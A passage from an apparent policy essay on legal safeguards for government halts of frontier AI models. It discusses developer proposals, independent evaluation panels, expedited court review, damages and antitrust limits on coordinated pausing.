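Two days before the June halt, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the legal power to block a model that third-party assessment finds "to present unacceptable risks", with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei wanted the testing to be mandatory.

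Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations if their developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich newcomer with no sales, which the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt. But a company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt under the framework, however dangerous its model was.

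Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards to keep the agency's discretion from becoming too broad. That aim is reasonable, but the hard details are undecided. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The proposal would do less to protect incumbents if assessors gave every covered model the same tests and published comparable results.

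OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares Anthropic's plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. An evaluator without a veto has less power to abuse, but the government would still need some other power to deal with a model that failed.

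In an emergency, the evaluators should also be independent of the officials who order the halt. CAISI, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license outside bodies to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring. But such an assessment might show that a company is careless without showing whether its model has the same flaw as a competitor's.

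A standing panel could fill this gap if its members already had security clearances and access to the main developers' models. Requiring its approval first might delay a halt by a day or more, so it would be better to let the halt begin and have the panel report within a week. In June, one of the best-known outside opinions on Amazon's findings came from an expert whom Anthropic had chosen. A panel that had also seen the National Security Agency's evidence would have been more convincing to both sides. Its members would need to disclose their own ties to developers, since most people with the right skills have some.

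#### Fast court review

A law can require a court to act quickly, as Dodd-Frank does. If a failing firm's directors oppose orderly liquidation, the Treasury secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for permission, and the liquidation goes ahead if the court doesn't rule within 24 hours. But the judge considers only whether the company is a financial company and whether it is in default or close to it, not whether officials spared a similar firm.

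A court reviewing an AI halt would need to consider that, and it could not do so well in 24 hours because nobody would have tested the competitors' models yet. A hearing after ten days would let the judge see the test results and the panel's report. For the June controls, the hearing would have taken place on 22 June, eight days before they ended. The judge might still have deferred to officials on national security, but the officials would have had to defend the order with evidence.

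Casey and Posner don't want courts to block otherwise lawful bailouts. They suggest that Congress could let firms claim damages from the government afterward, but warn that even this can make officials hesitate. They think making officials personally liable would go too far. Rasmussen and Skeel's *Governmental Intervention in an Economic Crisis* likewise combines rules of thumb for intervening with oversight afterward.

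Damages would be useful for short halts, which may end before a court can rule. But the government could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for a few weeks' halt on a leading model, and an official who feared that bill might not act in time. Congress could limit damages to cases where officials ignored the required tests or gave false reasons. The case for letting judges end a halt is also stronger than the case for letting them block a bailout. A firm whose rescue is wrongly blocked on a Sunday night may be bankrupt by Monday. Officials can return with better evidence if a judge wrongly restores a model, though attackers may use it in the meantime.

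### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Developers could also agree to stop together, which would leave officials with fewer choices about whom to halt. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all study the danger, add precautions, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

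Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or follow a legal requirement.

The scheme would reduce a competitor's reward for exposing a rival's flaw, since the competitor might have to pause too. But it would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about dangers, because a failed test would disrupt the whole industry. A common auditor would reduce this problem if it chose the tests itself. A developer outside the scheme could also keep working during a pause and gain on all the members.

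Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the main legal obstacle is antitrust law. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading developers to delay their products could look like a cartel. If three companies agreed to hold back their new models for three months, customers would have to keep paying for the old ones and the companies would save the cost of competing, whether or not the danger was real.

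A voluntary pause that each company decides on alone carries the least legal risk but gives the others the least assurance. A common auditor could keep companies from exchanging plans and prices, but their agreement to pause would still pose a legal risk. The legally safest joint pause is one that Congress requires or expressly permits, with limits on what developers may discuss. In June 2026, such a scheme might have led to tests of every leading model before officials acted against one. It would have been too slow if developers had first needed to negotiate whether Amazon's finding counted as a failure.
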